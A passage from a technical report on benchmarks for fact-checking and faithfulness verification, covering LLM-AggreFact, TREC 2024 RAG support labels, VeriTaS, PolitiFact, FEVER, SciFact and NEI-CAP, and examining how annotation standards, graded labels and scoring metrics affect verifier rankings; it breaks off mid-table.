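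The next table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge. It also shows how many of the summaries labeled faithful contained an error according to all five judges. An annotator reviewed a sample of the sentences that all five had flagged, and the table shows how many the annotator found unfaithful. AggreFact-CNN consists of news summaries, and AggreFact-Other consists mainly of multi-sentence items from ExpertQA and RAGTruth. DiverSumm covers longer texts such as government reports and scientific papers.

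| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean correlated more strongly with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels behave more like an average than a minimum.

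The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because HaluEval's labels come from how the summaries were produced, not from annotators' judgments. The "faithful" summaries are reference summaries published with news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the "unfaithful" ones with deliberate errors. The 14% shows that some references contain unsupported text, but not that anyone reviewed that text and decided to accept it.

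That leaves AggreFact-Other as the only benchmark where people supplied the labels and the result had the same direction for all five judges. But its items often split badly into sentences. In a sample the researchers labeled by hand, 54% of the sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear, which left 28 usable ones. Only summaries that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences can distinguish the minimum from the mean, and only 4% of that sample was mixed. The result also depends on the measure. When the judges gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and the researchers used rank correlation, the minimum did better for four of the five judges.

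The check on the judges' error rates also has problems. In the paper's table, all five 95% confidence intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend above the tolerable limit of 17.5%, although the paper states that all the estimated rates, including their intervals, are below the limits. The calculation also assumes that false alarms and missed errors are equally likely, but the prompt told the judges to answer "not faithful" when in doubt. Extra false alarms hurt the minimum more than the mean, so they could produce the reported pattern even if the annotators were strict.

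The manual review is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any of this. The reviewer confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful and found only 6 that were clearly faithful. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, while the article reported that the manager was six games from winning the title. Since all five judges had to agree, these counts exclude any error that even one of them missed.

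However, some confirmed sentences are leftovers from a web page, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", rather than factual errors in the usual sense. Factcheck-Bench's annotators would probably have labeled that sentence "not a claim". An annotator who ignored it while judging a summary wasn't necessarily averaging.

The researchers repeated the test on single sentences, which are closer to most of LLM-AggreFact's items. They split about 10,000 human-labeled sentences into roughly five subclaims each. The mean again correlated more strongly than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets. All five judges rejected at least one subclaim in 13.9% of the "faithful" sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A manual check of ten such sentences from each dataset confirmed an unsupported subclaim in four from the first and five from the second. If those rates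 hold, about one "faithful" sentence in twenty contains an unsupported part, though samples of ten allow only a rough estimate. One sentence, for example, reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source established only that the majority had voted for it.

Annotators who produce such labels might notice a minor error and forgive it, or they might intend to be strict and miss it. Missed errors also look like averaging, because an annotator is more likely to overlook one bad sentence than three. Clearer instructions would help with forgiven errors but not much with missed ones. Labeling each part separately, as WiCE's workers did, should help with both.

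### How a lenient verifier can outrank a strict one

Suppose a benchmark has 100 summaries. Sixty are entirely supported, 20 contain one unsupported sentence that the annotators overlooked or forgave, and 20 have obvious errors. The gold labels are "supported" for 80 summaries and "unsupported" for 20.

A strict verifier that makes no mistakes accepts 60 summaries and rejects 40. A lenient verifier accepts all 80 that the annotators accepted, plus 2 of the 20 with obvious errors.

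| Verifier | Balanced accuracy against the human labels | Balanced accuracy under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, no mistakes | 87.5% | 100% |
| Lenient, misses two obvious errors | 95% | 72.5% |

The lenient verifier ranks first on the published labels even though it catches fewer than half of the summaries with errors. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that high agreement with human labels shows that a verifier behaves like the annotators, who may not have followed the benchmark's definition.

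On WiCE, a lenient verifier loses points for every partially supported claim it accepts, whereas other datasets favor leniency. LLM-AggreFact ranks verifiers by their average balanced accuracy across its datasets, so it may reward strictness on some datasets and penalize it on others.

ExpertQA's labels may be lenient or noisy. All 18 verifiers tested in *MiniCheck* had a balanced accuracy between 52% and 60% on it, where random guessing gets 50%. ExpertQA also supplies more than half of the items in AggreFact-Other, the benchmark where the judges flagged 40% of the "faithful" items. Accuracy might also be low because the documents are hard to check. Rechecking the labels is the only way to find out, and researchers later relabeled some of LLM-AggreFact's items.

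### Equal scores, different error rates

Verifiers with similar scores on LLM-AggreFact can also disagree about which claims are unsupported and how many there are. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five verifiers on its validation data. The two best, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Godbole and Jia counted the claims that both verifiers had rejected as a share of those that at least one had rejected. On 5 of 14 datasets, this overlap was below 50%. (They counted RAGTruth as four datasets, which is how eleven became fourteen.)

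On ExpertQA, the two verifiers had the same balanced accuracy but opposite strengths. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while the figures for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were nearly reversed. According to the human labels, about 22% of the claims are unsupported. At these rates, GPT-4-turbo would report about 37% as unsupported and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 52%, so a researcher using either to measure how often a chatbot makes unsupported claims would get a figure far above the human one.

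Whether the estimated error rate is too high or too low depends on the data as well as the verifier. On interview summaries from the TofuEval dataset, the five verifiers had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences for every summarization model, by up to 12.9 percentage points. Two of the MiniCheck models overestimated it. On RAGTruth, the verifiers generally overestimated the error rate.

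These errors grow when the strict rule is applied again to whole answers. Godbole and Jia count an answer as supported only if all its claims are. Under this rule, GPT-4-turbo's largest underestimate on the interview summaries rose from 12.9 to 29.8 points. For example, if 20% of claims are unsupported, independently of each other, then 49% of answers with three claims contain at least one unsupported claim. A verifier that flags only half of the unsupported claims and no supported ones would report that 10% of claims and 27% of answers are unsupported, which underestimates the true rates by 10 and 22 points.

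Misestimated error rates matter less if a verifier still correctly ranks the models that wrote the answers. On the eight datasets with answers from at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairwise comparisons wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. A comparison counts as wrong if the verifier finds a significant difference where the human labels show none, or misses one that they do show. These errors are less serious than the percentages suggest, because no verifier ever found a system significantly better when the human labels showed it to be significantly worse.

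Godbole and Jia also found that verifiers often accepted unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the document. For summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. A sentence copied from the source with one detail changed is a typical partially supported claim, and it has this kind of overlap. The verifiers also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

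Technical limits can make a verifier stricter as well. Some models can't read a long document at once, so they check a claim against one chunk at a time and accept it if any single chunk supports it. If one chunk confirms the tram's opening year and another confirms the number of stops, each supports only half of the claim, and a strict verifier rejects it. When Godbole and Jia forced Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to read long documents in chunks, it labeled about 6% fewer claims as supported, even though the evidence in the documents was the same.

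They recommend checking a verifier against human labels on each new kind of data, and adjusting its threshold for accepting claims if its error rates are off. This helps only as much as the human labels can be trusted. If annotators overlooked errors, adjusting a strict verifier to match their labels would make it miss errors too.

### DeepFact and the reliability of experts

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to research reports that AI agents write after searching the web. Its benchmark labels each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label. The benchmark keeps sentences whole because a model that splits them can introduce errors.

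DeepFact has no label for partial support, but unlike WiCE, it distinguishes a missing detail from a wrong one. Suppose the evidence confirms that the Velmouth tram opened in 1998, and the claim is "The tram opened in 1998 with 24 stops". The number of stops is a missing detail if the evidence doesn't give it, and a wrong one if the evidence gives a different number.

| Evidence about the stops | WiCE | LLM-AggreFact | DeepFact |
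|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 24 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Doesn't mention them | Partially supported | Unsupported | Inconclusive |
| Gives 30 | Partially supported | Unsupported | Contradictory |

Strict labeling depends on the annotator finding the weak part of a claim, so Huang and colleagues tested how well experts do this. They recruited PhD-level specialists and asked each to propose research questions in fields where they had published as first author. AI agents wrote reports on these questions, and each expert chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers then selected 40 important or risky claims from each report.

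A quarter of the items the experts checked were hidden tests with known answers. Four in five of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers had made these by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The experts knew that some items were tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full.

The experts labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since four fifths of the claims were unsupported, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. The experts must have caught between 51% and 76% of the altered claims, depending on how they did on the supported ones. Many of the alterations affected only one part of a plausible sentence, which fits the idea that some lenient labels in older benchmarks came from annotators missing unsupported details.

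The result doesn't mean that experts mislabel 39% of ordinary claims, because the researchers altered claims to resemble realistic mistakes, and such mistakes were probably much more common than in an unaltered report. Claims about scientific literature can also take hours to check, whereas many items in LLM-AggreFact come with a document of a few hundred words.

Huang and colleagues respond by letting the labels change. When a verifier's label differs from the benchmark's, the verifier submits its label with evidence, and an expert decides which case is stronger. Any accepted correction goes into the benchmark before the verifier is scored. The experts judged disputes much more accurately than they found errors unaided, and after four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, their accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%.

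As with CAAFC's removal of disputed claims, only disagreements trigger a review, so errors that the expert and every verifier share go uncorrected. Unlike CAAFC, Huang and colleagues have an independent check, because they know the answers to the hidden tests whether or not anyone disputes them. But they chose supported test claims with a narrow scope and a clear citation, and they knew where the errors in the altered ones were, so accuracy may be lower on claims that require weighing several studies against one another.

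## TREC 2024 RAG and VeriTaS: graded labels and continuous scores

LLM-AggreFact has only two labels. With a graded scale, annotators can mark a sentence as partly supported, using either a middle label or a number, but they have to agree on where partial support begins and ends.

### Full, partial and no support

Research groups test their search systems on shared tasks at the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). One task in 2024 was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers checked the citations in 45 submissions on 36 topics.

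A judge read the first passage that each sentence cited. "Full support" means the passage supports everything in the sentence, "partial support" means it supports only some of it, and "no support" means it supports none of it. A sentence without a citation automatically counts as "no support".

As in WiCE, there is no label for contradiction, so a sentence with one wrong detail gets "partial support", just like one with a detail the passage doesn't mention.

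Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the average score of the sentences with citations, and weighted recall is the average score of all sentences. One submission had a precision of 0.698 but a recall of 0.445, because many of its sentences had no citation.

On 22 of the topics, human judges labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the same pairs. The judges and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs. The table breaks down the pairs by human label and GPT-4o label. Five of the nine percentages come from the paper, and the other four follow from its label totals.

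| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Only about 7% of the pairs are disagreements between "full" and "none", while 37% are between "partial" and either "full" or "none". The most common disagreement was GPT-4o choosing "partial" and the human choosing "none". When GPT-4o chose "partial", the human judges agreed only a third of the time and chose "none" 42% of the time.

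In one such case, a sentence claimed that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone calling her "way less naive" but doesn't mention discernment. Under the written definitions, GPT-4o's label of "partial" seems right and the human's label of "none" seems too strict.

The disagreements had less effect on the ranking of the submissions. The human and GPT-4o scores gave the same order in about nine in ten comparisons between two submissions. But GPT-4o gave higher scores, averaging 0.64 points per pair compared with 0.53 for the human judges.

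### When judges see the model's label first

On the other 14 topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own ("post-editing" in the paper). Agreement rose to 72%. Disagreements involving "partial" fell from 37% of pairs to 20%, but disagreements between "full" and "none" stayed at about 7.5%. The next table, again derived from the published figures, shows how often the judges chose the same label as GPT-4o.

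| GPT-4o's label | Same human label, from scratch | Same human label, post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 76% |
| Partial | 33% | 59% |
| None | 76% | 84% |

Anchoring could explain this pattern. People who see a suggested answer before judging tend to stay close to it, especially if they are unsure. A judge who can't decide between "partial" and "none" has little reason to overrule GPT-4o, but one who finds no support for a sentence that GPT-4o labeled as supported has a reason to do so.

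The suggestions may also have made the judges more accurate. Thakur and colleagues found that judges working from scratch sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. A suggested label of "full" or "partial" could have prompted judges to look again.

The study can't separate these explanations because the two conditions used different topics. GPT-4o's mix of labels was similar in both conditions, and the small difference would account for only one or two points of the 16-point rise, but the topics may have differed in difficulty in other ways. A better test would show judges deliberately wrong labels for some pairs and measure how often the judges correct them.

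If some of the extra agreement is due to anchoring, researchers who use post-edited labels as gold labels will overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, and probably that of models that tend to give similar labels.

To check who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 pairs on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs originally labeled from scratch and with the first judge on 31%. For the post-edited pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

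That conclusion rests on labels from one person, who judged only the disputed pairs, so shared mistakes went undetected, as they did in CAAFC. The new judge labeled half of the pairs "full", whereas GPT-4o labeled about half of them "partial" and the original judges labeled 47% "none". Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from where each judge drew the boundaries between labels, and a majority among three judges doesn't establish where those boundaries should be.

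### VeriTaS and the meaning of zero

In *VERITAS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) score claims on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. Their benchmark, VeriTaS, contains 25,000 claims drawn from the work of 104 fact-checking organizations, many with images or videos. About half of the claims are corrected versions that language models wrote, because fact-checkers rarely publish reviews of true claims.

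Four language models read the fact-checking article on each claim. They rate whether any image or video is authentic and in its proper context, whether the text is true, and whether missing context makes the claim misleading. The main score, called integrity, is the lowest of the ratings for media context, truth and missing context. The pipeline averages the four models' scores and drops a claim if those scores differ by more than 1.

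The scale measures confidence rather than degrees of truth. A score of 1 means that the claim is certainly acceptable as presented, −1 means that it certainly isn't, and 0 means that the evidence leaves the question completely open. A half-right claim therefore shouldn't score 0. If city records show that the Velmouth tram opened in 1998 with 30 stops, the claim that it opened in 1998 with 24 stops should probably score close to −1, because the evidence shows that it is wrong as stated.

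VeriTaS scores claims on a continuous scale, but only 94 of its 25,000 claims score between −1/3 and 1/3. It has no equivalent of TREC's "partial support".

The main measure of a verifier's performance is mean squared error, the average squared distance between its scores and the gold scores. A miss of 1/3 gives a squared error of about 0.11, while being certain of the wrong answer gives 4, which is 36 times as large. A verifier that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of about 1.

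To validate the gold scores, people read the same fact-checking articles and rated the claims on a seven-point scale. Rothermel and colleagues compared these ratings with the automated scores, sorting both into seven bins and then into three (negative, uncertain and positive).

| Automated scores | Claims | Accuracy, 7 bins | Accuracy, 3 bins | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
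| Full pipeline | 204 | 69.1% | 97.5% | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| Average of four models, no claims dropped | 207 | 68.6% | 97.6% | 0.035 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 207 | 73.4% | 95.7% | 0.071 | 0.099 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate than the pipeline when scores are grouped into seven bins, but less accurate with three. The pipeline has lower squared error, while Gemini has very slightly lower absolute error. The pipeline was scored on three fewer claims because it drops those on which its models disagree, but this doesn't explain why the ranking changes with the metric. Averaging the models' scores without dropping any claims covers the same 207 claims as Gemini and gives almost the same results as the full pipeline.

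Averaging probably explains this. Suppose people are certain that a claim is true and the four models answer 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The average is 0.75, which is closer to 2/3 than to 1, so it would count as wrong with seven bins but right with three, and its squared error would be 0.06. A single model can match the human rating exactly more often than the average does and still put more claims on the wrong side.

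These differences come from only a few claims. With three bins, the pipeline made about 5 errors and Gemini about 9. The total squared error was about 7 for the pipeline and 15 for Gemini, and two claims on which Gemini was certain of the wrong answer could account for that gap. The articles also already contained the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the comparison shows how well models convert a written verdict into a score, which is much easier than checking a claim.

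### Why squared error rewards doubt

The choice between squared and absolute error can also affect a comparison of verifiers. Suppose every gold score is 1 or −1, and a verifier's best guess is right with probability p. If it answers with a score of size s on the side of its guess, its expected squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(1 + s)²,

which is lowest at s = 2p − 1. A verifier that is right 80% of the time should answer 0.6, for an expected error of 0.64. Answering 1 every time would raise this to 0.80. The expected absolute error is 1 − (2p − 1)s, which is lowest at s = 1 whenever p is above one half. Squared error thus rewards a verifier for expressing the right amount of doubt, while absolute error rewards it for always sounding certain.

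Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models on claims from early 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest squared error, 0.453, compared with 0.632 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with scores grouped into three bins, Claude's accuracy was only 62.2%, compared with 81.4% for Gemini. Claude presumably gave more cautious scores, which is reasonable for events missing from its training data. With search, Claude still had the lower squared error (0.183 against 0.275), but the accuracies were almost equal, at 89.6% for Claude and 90.5% for Gemini.

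Claude's caution would help a newsroom that sends doubtful claims to a human fact-checker, but it would be less useful in an application that must accept or reject every claim immediately.

### PolitiFact claims with five, three and two labels

Unlike VeriTaS scores, PolitiFact's ratings are meant as degrees of truth. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of labels affects accuracy on 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures. They used four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which are now old, and gave them web search results that excluded known fact-checking sites.

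PolitiFact has six ratings, but the researchers counted "pants on fire", its rating for ridiculous falsehoods, as "false". That left five labels: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false" and "false". For the three-label version, they combined the two true labels and the two false ones and kept "half true" separate. For the two-label version, they also counted "half true" as true.

The table shows the accuracy of the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, when it received search results. The paper's baseline corresponds to guessing labels at random in proportion to their frequency. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

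| Labels | Best model | Random guessing | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40.5% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Three | 58.9% | 37.1% | 47.3% |
| Two | 73.4% | 50.1% | 52.7% |

Merging labels would produce some of this rise by itself. But the researchers prompted the models separately for each set of labels, so the models' answers could also have changed. Converting the five-label answers to two labels and rescoring them would show how much of the rise comes from merging alone.

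The two-label figure is also slightly uncertain. The paper reports a micro-F1 of 74.7% for the same test, although micro-F1 and accuracy should be equal when every claim has exactly one label. For the smallest model without search results, the two metrics differ by 12 points.

Sahitaj and colleagues count "half true" as true, whereas LLM-AggreFact counts partial support as negative. Either choice is defensible, because PolitiFact uses "half true" for statements that are partially accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. If "half true" counted as false, 67% of the claims would be false, and always answering "false" would score 14 points higher than the best constant answer does under the current grouping.

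The researchers expected the models' written explanations to get worse as the number of labels increased, but found no significant difference between the label sets. The evidence is weak because another language model graded the explanations, but it doesn't suggest that asking for a finer verdict harms the reasoning. The accuracy figures ignore the order of the ratings, although Vlachos and Riedel had recommended in 2014 taking that order into account.

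### Three meanings of "partial"

Studies also use the middle of a scale for different problems. At TREC, "partial" means the passage leaves part of the sentence unsupported. Other studies have a category for answers that are correct but incomplete, or for claims that exaggerate what the source establishes.

| Problem | Text being checked | What the source or reference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Part is unsupported | "The tram opened in 1998 with 24 stops" | The opening year but not the number of stops |
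| Correct but incomplete | "The tram opened in 1998" | The opening years of the tram and its extension |
| Overstated | "The tram carries 4,000 passengers a day" | A figure of 4,000 for the busiest days only |

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) uses "partially supported" for answers that leave out something in a reference answer. For example, when the question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started, the reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. Zhang counts an answer with only the 1923 date as partially supported, though TREC's judges would presumably give it full support.

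Zhang created these labels by rule. Copies of the reference answer count as supported, and answers containing only the first half of its items count as partially supported. Language models then judged the answers in several ways. One method, similar to FActScore, splits the answer into claims and checks each against the reference. Another judges the answer as a whole, and a third splits the reference and checks whether the answer covers each part.

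On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the partially supported answers when it split the answer into claims, 46.5% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference instead. This is expected, because splitting an answer doesn't reveal the claims it omits.

Zhang also labeled 60 answers from three datasets by hand. These labels differed from the rule-based ones on nine answers, all from ASQA. The rule had labeled all nine "partially supported", but Zhang chose "supported" because he or she considered them correct, though not exhaustive. The table shows how many of Claude Opus 4.6's judgments on the 60 answers matched each set of labels.

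| Method | Rule-based labels | Zhang's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 | 54 |
| Judge the whole answer | 55 | 52 |
| Split the reference | 59 | 50 |

The order of the methods reverses completely, and the same happens with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite. The sample is small, and Zhang acknowledges that there was only one annotator, who may have seen the models' verdicts. The hand labels also don't follow one clear standard. Zhang accepted nine of the ten half-answers from ASQA as supported but kept "partially supported" for all ten half-lists from another dataset, QAMPARI, although every item on those lists was correct too. Even so, the test shows that changing the meaning of "partial" can change which method looks best.

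*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) examined 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three language models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description, then labeled it "supported" or one of several kinds of "unsupported", including "overstated" for claims that exaggerate the certainty or scope of the evidence. An overstated claim therefore counts as unsupported when the results are reduced to two labels, though many judges using TREC's scale would probably choose "partial".

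Overstated claims account for most of the difference between the three judges. On general-knowledge questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 18.7% of the claims unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found about 6% and 6.5%. Without the overstated claims, the figures would be about 7.4%, 5.6% and 5.8%.

People don't agree on this boundary either. In a check of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the human annotator considered supported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for overstatement. A second annotator labeled 101 other claims and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on only six. Because the samples differ, the second annotator may have been stricter or may have had clearer claims.

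Each problem also needs a different correction. A writer could fix the unsupported number of stops by deleting it or finding a source, the omission by adding the year the extension opened, and the exaggeration by writing "up to 4,000 passengers". Splitting claims into smaller ones separates the supported year from the unsupported number, but it doesn't help much with omissions or exaggeration. If a benchmark labels all three texts "partial", a verifier's accuracy on that label doesn't show which of the problems the verifier can detect.

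### Are grades worth the disagreement?

The TREC data provide the clearest case against a middle label. On the pairs that people labeled from scratch, Cohen's kappa between the human judges and GPT-4o is about 0.34 with three labels. It rises to about 0.47 if "partial" is merged with "none", and to 0.37 if it is merged with "full". The judges therefore have trouble with the middle label itself, beyond any effect of having more labels to choose from.

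But most disagreements are between adjacent labels. Squared-distance weighted kappa, which penalizes these less, is about 0.51 with three labels, though it isn't strictly comparable with the unweighted values.

The half point that the TREC organizers chose to award for partial support is arbitrary. A sentence gets the same half point whether one or four of its five details are unsupported. This choice has a large effect on how lenient GPT-4o appears. On the from-scratch pairs, its average score is 11 points out of 100 higher than the human judges'. The gap would be about 5 points if partial support earned nothing and 17 if it earned full credit.

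This is still better than having only two labels, because anyone who thinks half a point is too generous can recalculate the TREC scores from the published label counts. As with refuted and unsettled claims, it seems best to record the finer labels even if a benchmark will mainly report two-label accuracy, and to publish the result for each way of merging them.

The case for very fine scales is weaker. In the VeriTaS validation, people and the pipeline nearly always agreed on whether a claim was acceptable, but on the seven-bin scale they chose different bins for almost a third of the claims. Rothermel and colleagues don't report how often two people chose the same bin. If two people matched only about 70% of the time, a verifier that matched the human labels much more often would mostly be reproducing one group's habits in using the scale.

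## FEVER and SciFact: what "not enough information" means

Benchmarks with separate labels usually assign "not enough information" (NEI) to a claim that VeriTaS would score 0. The label depends on both the claim and the evidence the verifier receives. For example, "The Velmouth tram opened in 1998" is NEI if the verifier receives a page about the town's bakeries, but supported if it receives the operator's official history.

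For a supported claim, an annotator can use the sentence that supports it as evidence. An NEI claim has no such sentence, so anyone who builds an NEI test item has to choose a text to pair with the claim, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

### FEVER's missing evidence

FEVER's annotators could label a claim NEI only if it was too general or too specific for any information in Wikipedia to support or refute it. But they checked only part of Wikipedia. The annotation tool showed them the introduction of the main page and of the pages it linked to, and they could add others. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

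For 1% of the data, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia without a time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of the evidence the experts found. Much of the missed evidence was redundant, so missing it didn't necessarily make a label wrong. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. In a separate check of 227 examples, the researchers found only four wrong labels.

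The guidelines also made NEI broader than you would expect from common sense. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators were supposed to choose NEI unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. A verifier that used ordinary background knowledge would probably answer "refuted" and be marked wrong.

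Annotators recorded no evidence for NEI claims, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some before they could train a verifier. They tried using either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page that a search ranked closest to the claim. The table shows the accuracy of their better model on the development set.

| NEI evidence in training | Tested with annotated evidence | Tested with search results | Search results, correct evidence required |
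|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |
| Sentence from the closest page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

Random sentences look better in the first test, where the NEI claims presumably came with the same kind of evidence as in training. A sentence about an unrelated topic is easy to spot. But a search returns sentences related to the claim, and the model trained on random sentences often misclassified them as supporting or refuting it.

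The last column follows FEVER's main scoring rule, which counts a "supported" or "refuted" label as correct only if the system also returns the right evidence. NEI needs no evidence, so a system that always answered NEI would score 33.3% on the balanced test set, slightly more than the 31.87% that Thorne and colleagues report for their best pipeline. Without the evidence requirement, the same pipeline scored 50.91%.

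### SciFact's silent abstracts

In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied the three labels to biomedical research. Annotators read sentences in which one article cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without seeing the cited article's abstract. An expert also wrote negated versions of some claims. Other annotators then decided whether the abstract supported each claim, refuted it or contained no information about it.

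SciFact assigns these labels to pairs of a claim and an abstract because deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Of its 1,409 claims, 516 have no evidence in any cited abstract.

Many of those 516 claims probably have evidence in the full article. Scientists normally cite work that supports what they write, but an abstract leaves out most of an article's findings. So "no information" in SciFact often means only that a finding wasn't important enough for the abstract. Wadden and colleagues used abstracts partly because annotators in earlier projects had agreed poorly on full documents.

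SciFact's scoring gives no credit for recognizing claims with not enough information (NEI). It computes an F1 score over the abstracts that contain evidence. If a claim has no such abstracts and the system returns none, the score doesn't change, but if the system returns one anyway, precision falls. In FEVER, by contrast, a third of all points come from NEI claims.

*SciFact-Open* (2022) labels an abstract NEI unless somebody identified it as evidence. The label therefore also covers abstracts on unrelated topics and any evidence the annotators missed.

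### Nobody looked, or nobody knows

NEI also means different things in different datasets. In their survey, Vladika and Matthes report that SciFact uses it when none of the candidate abstracts contain suitable evidence. In other scientific datasets, it means that relevant evidence exists and shows that the question is unsettled.

The claim that living near the Velmouth tram line raises the risk of asthma could be NEI in either sense. It is NEI in the first sense if no article in the collection deals with it, and in the second if a review of six studies found them too small to give an answer. A better search might settle the first case, but in the second the search has already succeeded, and a reader should learn that scientists don't know. The two cases also require different skills from a verifier, which has to detect that a related text lacks the decisive information in the first case but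 may only have to recognize a phrase like "further research is needed" in the second.

"Not enough information" takes on a third meaning when a language model answers from memory. A prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defines "uncertain" to include both ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting literature and cases where the model lacks enough knowledge. The same prompt defines "refute" to include claims that no known experimental evidence substantiates. If a model has no information about any study on trams and asthma, either label could fit, while SciFact's annotators would have chosen "no information".

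*TRUE* (2022) avoids these distinctions by treating FEVER's supported claims as consistent with the evidence and all the others as inconsistent.

### Removing evidence, and never having any

Researchers can also create insufficient evidence by removing parts of evidence that settles a claim. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues did this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) to test whether models could detect the omission. The remaining text is still on topic, so a verifier can't succeed just by detecting unrelated text. However, removing a sentence doesn't always make the evidence insufficient, since another sentence may contain the same information.

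False claims raise a different problem. Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych (2022) argued that fact-checking datasets are unrealistic for misinformation because they assume the necessary evidence is available, when counter-evidence may be missing. If somebody invents a rumor this morning that the Velmouth tram will close, there may be no page yet that contradicts it. A verifier that follows the evidence has to answer NEI, although the rumor is false. Its accuracy on older false claims, which people have already refuted in writing, is weak evidence of how useful it would be against a new rumor.

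### NEI-CAP: changing only the NEI evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) measures how much the choice of NEI evidence matters. Its protocol, NEI-CAP, records how each NEI item got its evidence. The paper uses five versions of a SciFact test set, each with 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims. The supported and refuted items stay comparable across versions, and only the evidence for the NEI claims changes.

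| Kind of NEI evidence | What the verifier receives | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker in place of evidence | 2 |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable places in a document that don't decide the claim | about 22 |
| Unrelated passage | Text that belongs to a different claim or document | 182 |
| Near miss | Text that a keyword search ranks highly but that doesn't settle the claim | about 225 |
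| Cited but not decisive | Text from a document cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it | about 211 |

The lengths marked "about" are derived from the published averages for whole test sets. Those averages also imply that the evidence for supported and refuted claims is about 266 tokens (words or parts of words) long on average.

The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, separately on each kind of NEI evidence and tested it on all five. The table gives the F1 score for the NEI label, averaged over three training runs. It omits the position-biased evidence, and its last row was calculated for this report.

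| Trained on | Tested on placeholders | Unrelated passages | Near misses | Cited but not decisive |
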